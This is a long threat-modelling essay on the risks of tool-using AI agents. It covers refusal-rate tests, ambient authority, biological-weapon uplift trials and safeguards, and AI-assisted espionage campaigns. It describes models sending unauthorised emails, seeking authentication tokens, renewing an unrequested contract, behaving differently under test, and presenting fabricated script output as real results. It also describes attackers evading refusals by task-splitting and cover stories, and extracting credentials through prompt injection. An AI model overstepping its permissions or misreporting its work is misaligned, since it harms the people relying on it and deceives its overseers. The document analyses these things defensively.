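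Researchers had seen signs of this earlier. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 malicious tasks that require several steps with simulated tools, and found that leading models of the time carried out many of them without a jailbreak. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, tested 100 harmful behaviours and found that models that refused as chatbots often went ahead as browser agents. The models in both studies are long out of date, and the studies are now useful mainly for showing that the problem appeared in products from more than one company.

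### What newer models refuse

Anthropic has since published refusal rates for several generations of models with tools. In one test, the model gets a sandboxed computer and 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, the production and spread of harmful content, and abuse at scale. In another, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, receives malicious requests. The table combines results from the February card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July.

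| Model | Card | Harmful computer tasks refused | Malicious Claude Code requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | February | 88.4% | 77.8%, or 97.4% with added instructions |
| Opus 4.6 | February | 88.3% | 83.2%, or 99.6% with added instructions |
| Opus 4.8 | July | 81.7% | 89.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | July | 84.7% | 92.4% |
| Mythos 5 | July | 85.7% | 90.3% |
| Opus 5 | July | 93.8% | 89.0% |

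Opus 5 refused the largest share of desktop tasks among these models, and most of its gains over Opus 4.8 were in tasks that involved compiling information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. It still failed to refuse the equivalent of seven tasks in 112. Progress across the earlier models doesn't appear steady, since Opus 4.8 refused fewer tasks than Opus 4.6. Comparing the two cards is risky because the February coding test had 49 malicious prompts and the July one had 61, and Anthropic says only that the July computer tasks are unchanged since Sonnet 5.

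In the coding tests, Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's refusal rate from 83.2 to 99.6 percent without changing its tools. It added instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives a model, and attached a reminder to each file the model read, telling it to consider whether the file was malicious. Success on legitimate requests also rose, from 91.8 to 95.6 percent. A threat model that cites a refusal rate should therefore state which setup produced it, and someone should check that the company's own product uses that setup.

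Refusal rates should be reported alongside the share of legitimate requests the model completes, because a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. In the July test, Sonnet 5 refused the highest share of malicious coding requests but completed only 91.6 percent of the sensitive or harmless ones, compared with 99.8 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic reported the same trade-off when it released Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate work. Staff whose requests are often refused tend to look for a tool with weaker safeguards.

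Opus 5 refused all 300 harmful requests about elections when each came as a single chat message, a rate about six percentage points higher than with a desktop. That difference can't be attributed to the desktop, because the requests were also different. In 120 longer conversations about elections, with no desktop involved, the model responded appropriately only 91 percent of the time. Some of what looks like an effect of tools may be an effect of length, because an agent's task usually takes many steps, and at each one the model could go along with something it should have refused.

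All these rates may make the models look somewhat safer than they are. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use, and thinks this may modestly reduce its cooperation with misuse during testing. A company with connectors can run a more informative like-for-like comparison with little effort, though the results will be rough. It can choose a few dozen requests that its own rules forbid, try each one in plain chat and then through each connector on a test copy, and have the same person grade the answers.

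To measure how well a model would perform if it agreed to help, Anthropic asked a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training to run a simulated social media influence campaign. The model had to obtain phone numbers and email addresses, open accounts, post, read replies and recover when the platforms banned its accounts. At the hardest setting, it scored a median of 23.5 out of 32 on a voter suppression campaign and 26 on one meant to inflame social divisions. Opus 4.8 scored 21 and 24. Anthropic judges that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction. The ordinary version of Opus 5 refused both tasks.

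This is a better guide to the action steps of a pathway than any chat test, because a real campaign would get stuck on the bans and the phone numbers. It also separates ability from willingness, and a pathway entry should do the same. The next model may invalidate an entry that rests on the model's inability, while a jailbreak or a badly configured product may invalidate one that rests on refusal even sooner.

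The interface also seems to affect unauthorised action. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager in coding and desktop work. In rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, and in internal use it aggressively sought authentication tokens. Prompting reduced some of this behaviour in coding but didn't help on the graphical desktop, so a safeguard that works with one tool may not work with another.

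### Ambient authority

Those tokens were worth going after because of the access they give. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes ambient authority, which is permission that a tool silently inherits from the environment in which it runs. This is a common way for agents to end up with more access than anyone intended. They are often in a similar position to someone at a colleague's unlocked laptop, who can send mail as that colleague without typing a password.

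Ambient authority is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the list of tools. A company might give a coding agent only a command line and think of it as a way to run tests. But if the machine also holds a key to the company's cloud storage, any command the agent runs may be able to use that key to reach the customer archive.

Goel gives two other cases that a reviewer could easily overlook, neither of which requires a software bug. In one, a carefully isolated agent can start the company's automated release process, which runs with production passwords, so the agent can cause changes that it couldn't make directly. In the other, an assistant serves a whole company through one account with broad permissions. When an employee asks for a document she has no right to open, the assistant fetches it because it uses that account's permissions rather than hers.

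He describes an agent as four parts, (M, T, E, P): the model, its tools, the environment they run in, and the authority available to it. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires. This is only notation, but it gives the analyst a good exercise, which is to list everything in P, cross out what the task needs, and look at what remains. It also shows why a laboratory's published tests can't settle the risk of a particular deployment, because the laboratory tests M with some tools in its own environment, while the customer supplies much of T, E and P.

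An agent can log in and do whatever an account allows even if the model never sees the password. Mudryi and colleagues describe how Browser Use, an open-source browsing agent, replaces secrets with placeholders before sending text to the model, then restores the real values just before it acts. This is worth doing because it keeps the password from the model's provider, but narrower credentials are what limit the agent's access. For the company-wide assistant, Goel suggests access tokens limited to what the requesting user may already do, though this adds administrative work and breaks some workflows.

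Goel also ran a small experiment with a GPT-5.1 agent that had five tools, including a command line and web requests. He ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards and ten times with them. In 40 percent of the runs without safeguards, the agent used the command line when simple file tools would have been enough. In the scenarios with secrets in the environment and with scripts that sent secrets out, all of these runs were unsafe. He reports that light safeguards, such as removing the secrets from the environment, substantially reduced unsafe behaviour.

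The experiment illustrates the problem but gives a poor estimate of how often it occurs. Four unsafe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 74 percent. Goel also designed the scenarios to expose the problem, and his definition of "unsafe" includes choosing an unnecessarily powerful tool, which may do no damage. The 100 percent figure therefore doesn't belong in the evidence field of an entry about a real product. The more believable lesson is that an agent will often use whatever authority is available, without an attacker having to do anything very clever.

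### Judging an agent by its reach

Companies can rarely remove every excess permission, so they need a way to judge how much damage the remaining ones could do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests three quantities. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the security controls working. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

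The invoice agent from earlier shows how these differ. Its reachable surface includes the accounts inbox, the supplier register and the payments system. If it may pay only known accounts and a clerk must approve every payment, its blast radius is much smaller, and it can't complete a theft alone. Now suppose the company gets tired of approving small bills and lets the agent pay anything under 500 dollars without approval. If the agent handles 300 invoices a day and there is no daily limit, it could pay out nearly 150,000 dollars in a day without anyone approving a payment. The company needs a cap on the daily total as well as on each payment.

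OpenAI's own example is also an invoice agent, but it involves no fraud. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up the agent's work, and tries to renew it. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, so every technical check passes. But renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. An employee would probably ask someone first, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't mention renewals. OpenAI concludes that a credential gives an agent access to a system but doesn't authorise everything the agent could do there. For an analyst, this means recording both what the agent's task permits and what its account permits, and examining the difference closely.

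Read access deserves as much attention as the ability to act. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each message. The approval limits what the agent sends, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records, and they may be able to leave by another permitted route. For a payroll file or a list of patients, read access may matter most, even though companies often treat read-only access as the safe option.

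A company can apply the method before anything has gone wrong, using facts it can look up. It doesn't have to predict what the model will want or how a hijacker will phrase his text. But OpenAI offers no evidence that companies that use the method have fewer or smaller incidents. The method also gives no probabilities, so it can't rank a large but unlikely loss against a small but likely one.

The blast radius also depends on which controls are actually running. Anthropic's contractor platforms had no classifiers for eleven months, and a blast radius calculated from its list of safeguards during that time would have been wrong. The figure is worth calculating twice, once with the controls working and once with the most important one switched off.

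For a malicious user who only wants knowledge, reach is nearly useless as a measure, and uplift is the better one.

### The objection that people could do it by hand

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that tools add much risk if the agent only does what its user could have done anyway. A capable person can already fill in forms, run programs and send mail.

The objection assumes that the person who wants the harm is the one using the model, which is true only of malicious users. A fraudster who hijacks a mail agent has no login, so he couldn't have carried out the steps by hand. The tools gave him access he would otherwise have had to steal. When a model takes unauthorised action, no person wants the harm. In both cases the risk without the tools was often zero, so the objection doesn't apply.

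When the user is malicious, how much tools add depends on the step. They usually add little where a pathway needs one careful action from somebody who already knows how to do it. An experienced intruder has his own programs, and an accountant forging a single invoice needs no help. A good entry should include this point and give tools little weight in such cases.

Tools can also increase harm by making a task easy to repeat. In the desktop test, Opus 4.6 refused to post fabricated customer testimonials across review sites. A person can write one false review without AI, but writing a thousand is tedious, and that tedium has probably prevented a fair amount of abuse. Suppose a fraud works on one target in a hundred, and a person working alone has the patience to try twenty. If the targets are independent, he has about an 18 percent chance of at least one victim. With agents that reach 500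 targets, the chance is over 99 percent and the expected number of victims is five, even though the fraud is no more likely to work on each target. Skilled people also use agents to save labour, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did.

The objection is weakest for a novice at a step where things usually go wrong. A beginner who copies a program from a chat window gets stuck at the first error message. An agent that runs the program can read the error, change the code and try again, so the beginner no longer needs the skill to diagnose it. How much this helps depends on the model, and it helps only where the computer can check whether the attempt worked.

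An organisation's staff also make mistakes and abuse their access, but they work at human speed and colleagues see some of what they do. Anthropic makes a similar point about sabotage. It would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed their output, and highly plausible if models routinely ran major technical workflows with very little oversight. This is the company's judgement, not a measurement, but it is right to emphasise oversight. A company that keeps human reviewers when it adds tools takes on much less risk than one that adds tools to replace them.

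The case that tools add little is strongest for physical steps. An agent can find a supplier, fill in an order form and correct a calculation, but it can't handle a pipette or notice that a culture smells wrong. Unless the agent can direct laboratory equipment or hire somebody, its tools help with physical work only as much as better instructions would help the person doing it by hand.

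## Biological weapons: ChatGPT agent and the laboratory trial of novices

Developers have had to decide how to rate models that can act as well as advise, even though making a biological weapon takes a good deal of physical work. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which uses a remote visual browser, runs code in a terminal and reads a user's files through connectors such as Google Drive. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the first launch to get that rating, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

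"High" means that a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and chose the rating as a precaution. Its previous models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to it. A precautionary rating is one way to deal with this "risk creep" problem.

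### The threat and its stages

OpenAI's threat model, built with outside specialists in biosecurity and virology, has two main pathways. In the first, a novice uses the model to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it. In the second, the model helps an expert create, modify and deploy a known threat. Only the first pathway defines "High", but OpenAI put safeguards in place against both before launch.

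OpenAI then looked for critical steps, which it defines as steps that an attacker can't easily do without, that several kinds of attacker face, and that AI could be central to completing. A bottleneck where people usually fail isn't critical by this definition if a model can't help with it. The definition makes sense for a company deciding which answers to block, but a pathway entry should still record the bottleneck, because it may be the main thing keeping the risk low.

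Developers describe the pathway publicly only in broad stages, which is enough detail for a public threat model. OpenAI's tests use five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The table combines magnification and formulation into one stage called production.

| Stage | In outline | Informational or physical |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing an aim and working out what the project needs | Informational |
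| Acquisition | Obtaining materials and equipment | Both: a search is informational, while taking delivery is physical |
| Production | Making and preparing the material | Mostly physical, though advice helps when something fails |
| Release | Carrying out the attack | Mostly physical, with some planning |

The last column is a rough judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) supports the distinction, warning that information alone may not remove the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum found that its members' thresholds all centre on significant help to people with limited scientific expertise, but the members hadn't agreed on how much help is "significant".

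OpenAI expects an attacker to need the model's help over weeks or months. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic similarly expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries, though it concedes that it isn't sure. Both companies therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a domain. OpenAI can also hope to ban an attacker before he finishes, but a ban would come too late if one long session were enough to produce a usable plan. Tools make the assumption of prolonged help a little weaker, because testers found that ChatGPT agent could handle background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single interaction.

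### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic separates known biological weapons from novel ones because the model would play a different role in each. It worries that the model could raise a novice to the level of an expert in known weapons. To help a skilled, well-funded group develop a novel weapon, the model would have to work more like a team of world-class specialists. Anthropic considers harm from a novel weapon highly unlikely, because someone would have to try to develop one, succeed, and then use it or accidentally release it. It still prioritizes this threat because the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19.

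It also gives biological weapons priority over chemical ones for now. A chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to intervene, whereas a pathogen can spread by itself.

A trial with novices therefore provides evidence about known weapons but very little about novel ones. For novel weapons, Anthropic admitted in February that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter. It had PhD-level participants work out a protocol for a difficult virology task, and they averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more would rule out the higher level of danger. The result was reassuring about Claude Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't help in some other way, and even success on this one task wouldn't have shown that a model could help invent a weapon.

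### How good was the case for "High"?

To measure ability separately from willingness, OpenAI gave many of its testers a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, which lacks the usual training to refuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found it roughly as good as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks that didn't depend much on finding and combining sources. On ten very hard questions that did depend on this, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The test was small, and it probably exaggerates the difference somewhat because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong.

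Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with the model. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, perhaps by reducing days of research to minutes. They thought beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the real threat would come from a persistent, resourceful novice. Some of the model's errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person.

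Other results gave little support for a higher rating. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It scored highest among the OpenAI models compared on a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42 percent.

OpenAI also gave contractors with science backgrounds outside biology two written quizzes about known biological threats. They took one quiz with ordinary search tools and the other with ChatGPT agent available. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7 to 50.5 percent on one topic and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 percent on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. The contractors also used a pre-release version of the product, whose refusals and filters may have held their scores down. The result is therefore better evidence about that product than about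 the model's underlying ability.

The case for uplift was weak for novices and rather better for people with some training. The "High" threshold concerns novices, so it doesn't capture the better-supported finding well, and OpenAI was right to add the second pathway.

### Safeguards for a model with tools

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse to help with weapons and to keep its answers general on dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or an attack. As the agent works, a fast classifier picks out content related to biology, and a second model checks whether that content is dangerous. This monitoring covers all the product's traffic, including external tool calls as well as the user's messages and the final answer. Scanning the tool calls matters because an agent can find or pass on something harmful during a task without mentioning it in the final answer.

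On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught about 84 percent of the dangerous content, and about 65 percent of what it flagged was dangerous. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, found three ways past some of the defences but none past all of them. It warned that the system relies heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched all seven. The institute had non-public information that an ordinary attacker would lack, but given how many attacks it found, the early defences still seem to have been quite weak.

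OpenAI also limited the terminal's network access, mostly to downloading images and certain datasets. It did this to counter prompt injection, but the restriction should also make it harder for a script to place an order or control remote equipment. The browser can still fill in forms, so OpenAI blocks some websites and tells the model not to buy regulated goods.

ChatGPT agent asks the user for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This is a sensible safeguard against mistakes and hijacking, but it is nearly useless against a malicious user, who will approve the action. A pathway entry shouldn't list it as a safeguard when the user is the source of harm.

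### The laboratory trial

All the tests so far were done on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

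The trial gave much better evidence than a quiz would have. Its tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical guidance. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged success didn't know which group had produced each sample. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

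The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

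Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval). They hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The estimate is also for a single task, so multiplying it across the stages of a pathway would wrongly assume that it applies equally to each.

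The AI group had an advantage at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. With more time, the group might have turned some of that progress into finished work. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do the physical work. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning, which a novice would have trouble noticing.

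### What the null result can exclude

The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates, 5.2 and 6.6 percent, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so they don't prove that AI doesn't help.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial can't exclude the relative effect it was designed to find. But only four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, so the true success rate with AI is probably no higher than about 13 percent, which excludes the 40.4 percent they expected.

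| Claim about novices using mid-2025 models | What the trial shows |
|---|---|
| About 40 percent complete the core tasks in eight weeks | Excluded |
| AI triples the chance of completing them | Outside the interval, but not by much |
| AI doubles the chance | Not excluded |
| AI makes no difference | Not excluded |
| AI helps to obtain materials or set up a laboratory | Not tested |
| Newer models, or models with laboratory tools, help much more | Not tested |

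The untested claims matter most for a model with tools. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, so the completion rates probably overstate the attacker's chance of success. The measured uplift could be too high or too low, since AI might help more or less with the parts the trial left out.

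An earlier trial by Anthropic produced a larger figure. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63 percent, 2.53 times the 25 percent average of those with only the internet. Anthropic had set its threshold for stronger protections at 2.8 times, but adopted them anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

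Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. A grader can award marks for the good parts of a plan that would fail in the laboratory. A threat model should therefore treat the 2.53 figure as evidence about the planning stage, not as the chance of completing the whole pathway.

### What tool access changes

Literature search has the clearest measured benefit, mainly at the planning stage. Besides the evidence from SecureBio's ten questions, OpenAI found that browsing somewhat improved answers to questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up from colleagues. This is a little surprising because developers often assume a model can't supply tacit knowledge, although answering a question about a technique is easier than carrying it out.

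The evidence on biological design software has changed faster. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use one such program, the agent could not install or run it. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. A novice might have wasted weeks on that output. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower threshold on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks, which require specialist software and databases, and the upper threshold on three. These tasks test work on a computer, and a good design may still fail in the laboratory.

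Specialised models can already produce designs that work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used generative AI to help design complete genomes, 16 of which became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. An expert team did this work, so it is better evidence of what the design models can do than of what a novice could do with a general-purpose agent.

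The measurements of purchasing come from simulations. ChatGPT agent partly succeeded at a SecureBio task that involved getting past an established control on access to pathogens, and it avoided an error that had tended to stop earlier models. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, given five attempts, scored 0.91 on one long test of acquisition planning and laboratory protocols, above the threshold of 0.8. A simulated order doesn't show whether a real supplier would question the buyer or refuse to ship.

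Automated laboratories could matter most, because they might replace the hands-on skill that the novices in the trial lacked. OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can use connected equipment to make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. The company Sequitur Research ran the test entirely in simulation, with three benign organisms. The test is useful as an early warning, but a simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong with real samples and machines.

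Some of the people probing these limits are already experts rather than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of biological research that it had blocked, and said it had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts over 30 days. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users in the five cases were working scientists who had hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic couldn't tell whether they intended harm.

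The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that these users were mostly using older, less restricted models that Anthropic had judged too weak to give a skilled user much help. The cases don't show that anybody was making a weapon, but they are a good reason to give experts a separate pathway entry. The hard part of designing a safeguard for experts is judging their intent, which a test of scientific difficulty won't do.

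### Current ratings and the argument over precaution

Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological ability. CB-1 concerns known weapons and roughly corresponds to OpenAI's "High" level. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold in May and calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

| Model | Rating | Qualification |
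|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | No definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | Treated as High | The same |
| Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | A "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Not more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as CB-1 | Same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5 |

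In this table, "treated" indicates a precaution, not a claim that anyone has demonstrated the ability. OpenAI repeated its precautionary wording for GPT-5. Anthropic likewise says it treats Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1, and it uses similar wording for Opus 5.

The verdict on Mythos 5 is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic thinks the model without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet places it below CB-2. It reached the same verdict on the later Mythos 5.1. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR point out that this assessment depends on evaluations with people, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 they know of dates from May 2026. Trials with people are probably better evidence, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models.

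This delay is the best argument for precautionary ratings. If a model counts as safe until a trial proves otherwise, it may be in public use for months before anyone has the evidence. gentic.news argues that missing evidence therefore biases ratings towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he anticipates a major disruption or a real biological incident linked to AI within a year. This is one policy specialist's forecast, and the trial results neither confirm it nor rule it out.

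Precautions can also hinder people, mainly legitimate researchers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to hazardous and benign biology prompts. One Anthropic model scored only about 37 percent for answering benign prompts, before rising to about 57 percent in early November. In February, Anthropic had chosen not to extend its classifiers to every use that might help with novel weapons, because doing so could harm life sciences research.

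Outsiders may also find it hard to check what a precautionary rating has achieved. The online critique *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI didn't say whether it had implemented the security controls required for "High", and that the standard is too vague for outsiders to test such a claim.

For known weapons, precaution still seems the better choice. A developer can loosen an overcautious filter within days, but it can't take back help already given to an attacker. Because a precautionary rating isn't evidence of what the model can do, a pathway entry should list "treated as High" with the safeguards and use the evidence field for the trial results, including the intervals and the age of the models.

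## Cyberattack by a malicious user: the 2025 espionage campaign

In biology, an agent's tools are of little use once someone has to handle a sample. Cyberattacks have almost no such physical step, because intruders do nearly everything on a computer. The 2025 espionage campaign also provides a real case to study, though most of what outsiders know about it comes from one company.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the user was a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government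 agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours and took weekends off. Klein said he couldn't disclose the rest of the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the attribution.

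The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also built a program that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to copies of the model. Each job looked like ordinary security work, so a filter that judged one request at a time had little chance of detecting the attack. The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. A pathway entry should therefore list monitoring across whole accounts as a separate safeguard from refusals, and note that in this case it worked only after some intrusions had succeeded.

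### The attack chain

An attack chain, which security engineers often call a kill chain, is the sequence of stages in an intrusion. The table follows Anthropic's six phases. The last column is partly a judgement about what the tools added.

| Stage | The model's part | The operators' part | What tools contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and persuaded the model that the work was defensive | Little |
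| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Started the work | A browser for inspecting websites, and scanners for listing services |
| Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack | Code execution, which showed the model whether an attempt had worked |
| Moving further inside | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to sensitive systems | Remote commands, which let the model use those credentials itself |
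| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the results by intelligence value | Approved what to take | Direct queries, with no person copying results back and forth |
| Records and handover | Kept notes on the whole attack | Apparently passed access to other teams | Saved files, from which a later session could resume |

A chat model could have advised on most of these stages, but a person would have had to copy every command and result between the chat window and the target. Klein says attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbots in March 2025. Six months later, in one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

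The attackers connected the tools themselves through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other programs. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. A developer that leaves a browser out of its product therefore hasn't removed browsing from this pathway if users can attach one. In the "tools needed" field, the analyst should record who supplies each tool.

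### How much the model did by itself

Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In its shorter summary of the case, it estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The percentage is based on the number and pace of requests, so it reflects how much work the model did more than how important that work was. An operator who spends five minutes approving an attack does very little of the work, but the framework would not proceed without that approval.

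"Tactical" also seems to leave out the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. The operators also had to check the model's results, because it overstated findings, claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

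Many security specialists thought the report gave too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to look for the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same complaint, and a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those organisations, but nobody else can verify the account.

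Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools. This is the question of marginal risk. The closest answer is Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people, but he didn't publish a calculation to support it.

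Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed. Anthropic largely agrees about the techniques, but familiar techniques can still add a lot of risk if attackers had been limited by a shortage of people to carry them out. The critics are right about the evidence, and the entry should present it as one company's account of its own investigation, but they haven't shown that the campaign was unimportant.

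### Where the bottleneck moved

Before agents, a group that wanted to break into 30 organisations needed enough skilled people to work on all of them. If the model took over 80 to 90 percent of that labour, the same staff could cover five to ten times as many targets. Klein's figure of ten people fits the upper end. Any single break-in did not necessarily become more likely to succeed, since finding a way into a well-protected target may have remained the bottleneck.

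For GTG-1002, the new bottlenecks were building the framework, checking the model's claims, and keeping access to a model whose developer was monitoring its use. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which cover December 2025 to August 2026, suggest that building a framework and keeping access have since become easier. Anthropic found GTG-1002's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. Publicly available frameworks now do much of what GTG-1002 had to build itself.

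The attackers varied a good deal:

- A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and rebuilt the software until they no longer did.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, GTG-10007, targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
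- Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion collective went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- A lone French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform.

The activist ran his campaign for a month on stolen API keys. An attacker therefore doesn't need his own account, which the developer could ban, though the 2025 case might suggest that he does. With a stolen key, his requests mix with those of a real customer, who pays for them. The pathway's "starting point" field should include stolen access, and the developer needs a way to notice when a trusted customer's use suddenly changes.

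Another group, GTG-50020, got its keys by prompt injection. It planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which caused the system to reveal the credentials it held. The group then used those credentials for further attacks. The same attacker can therefore hijack somebody else's model and become a malicious user of another. The hijacking and the later misuse need separate, cross-referenced pathway entries, because the vendor could have stopped the first and the developer of the misused model could have stopped the second.

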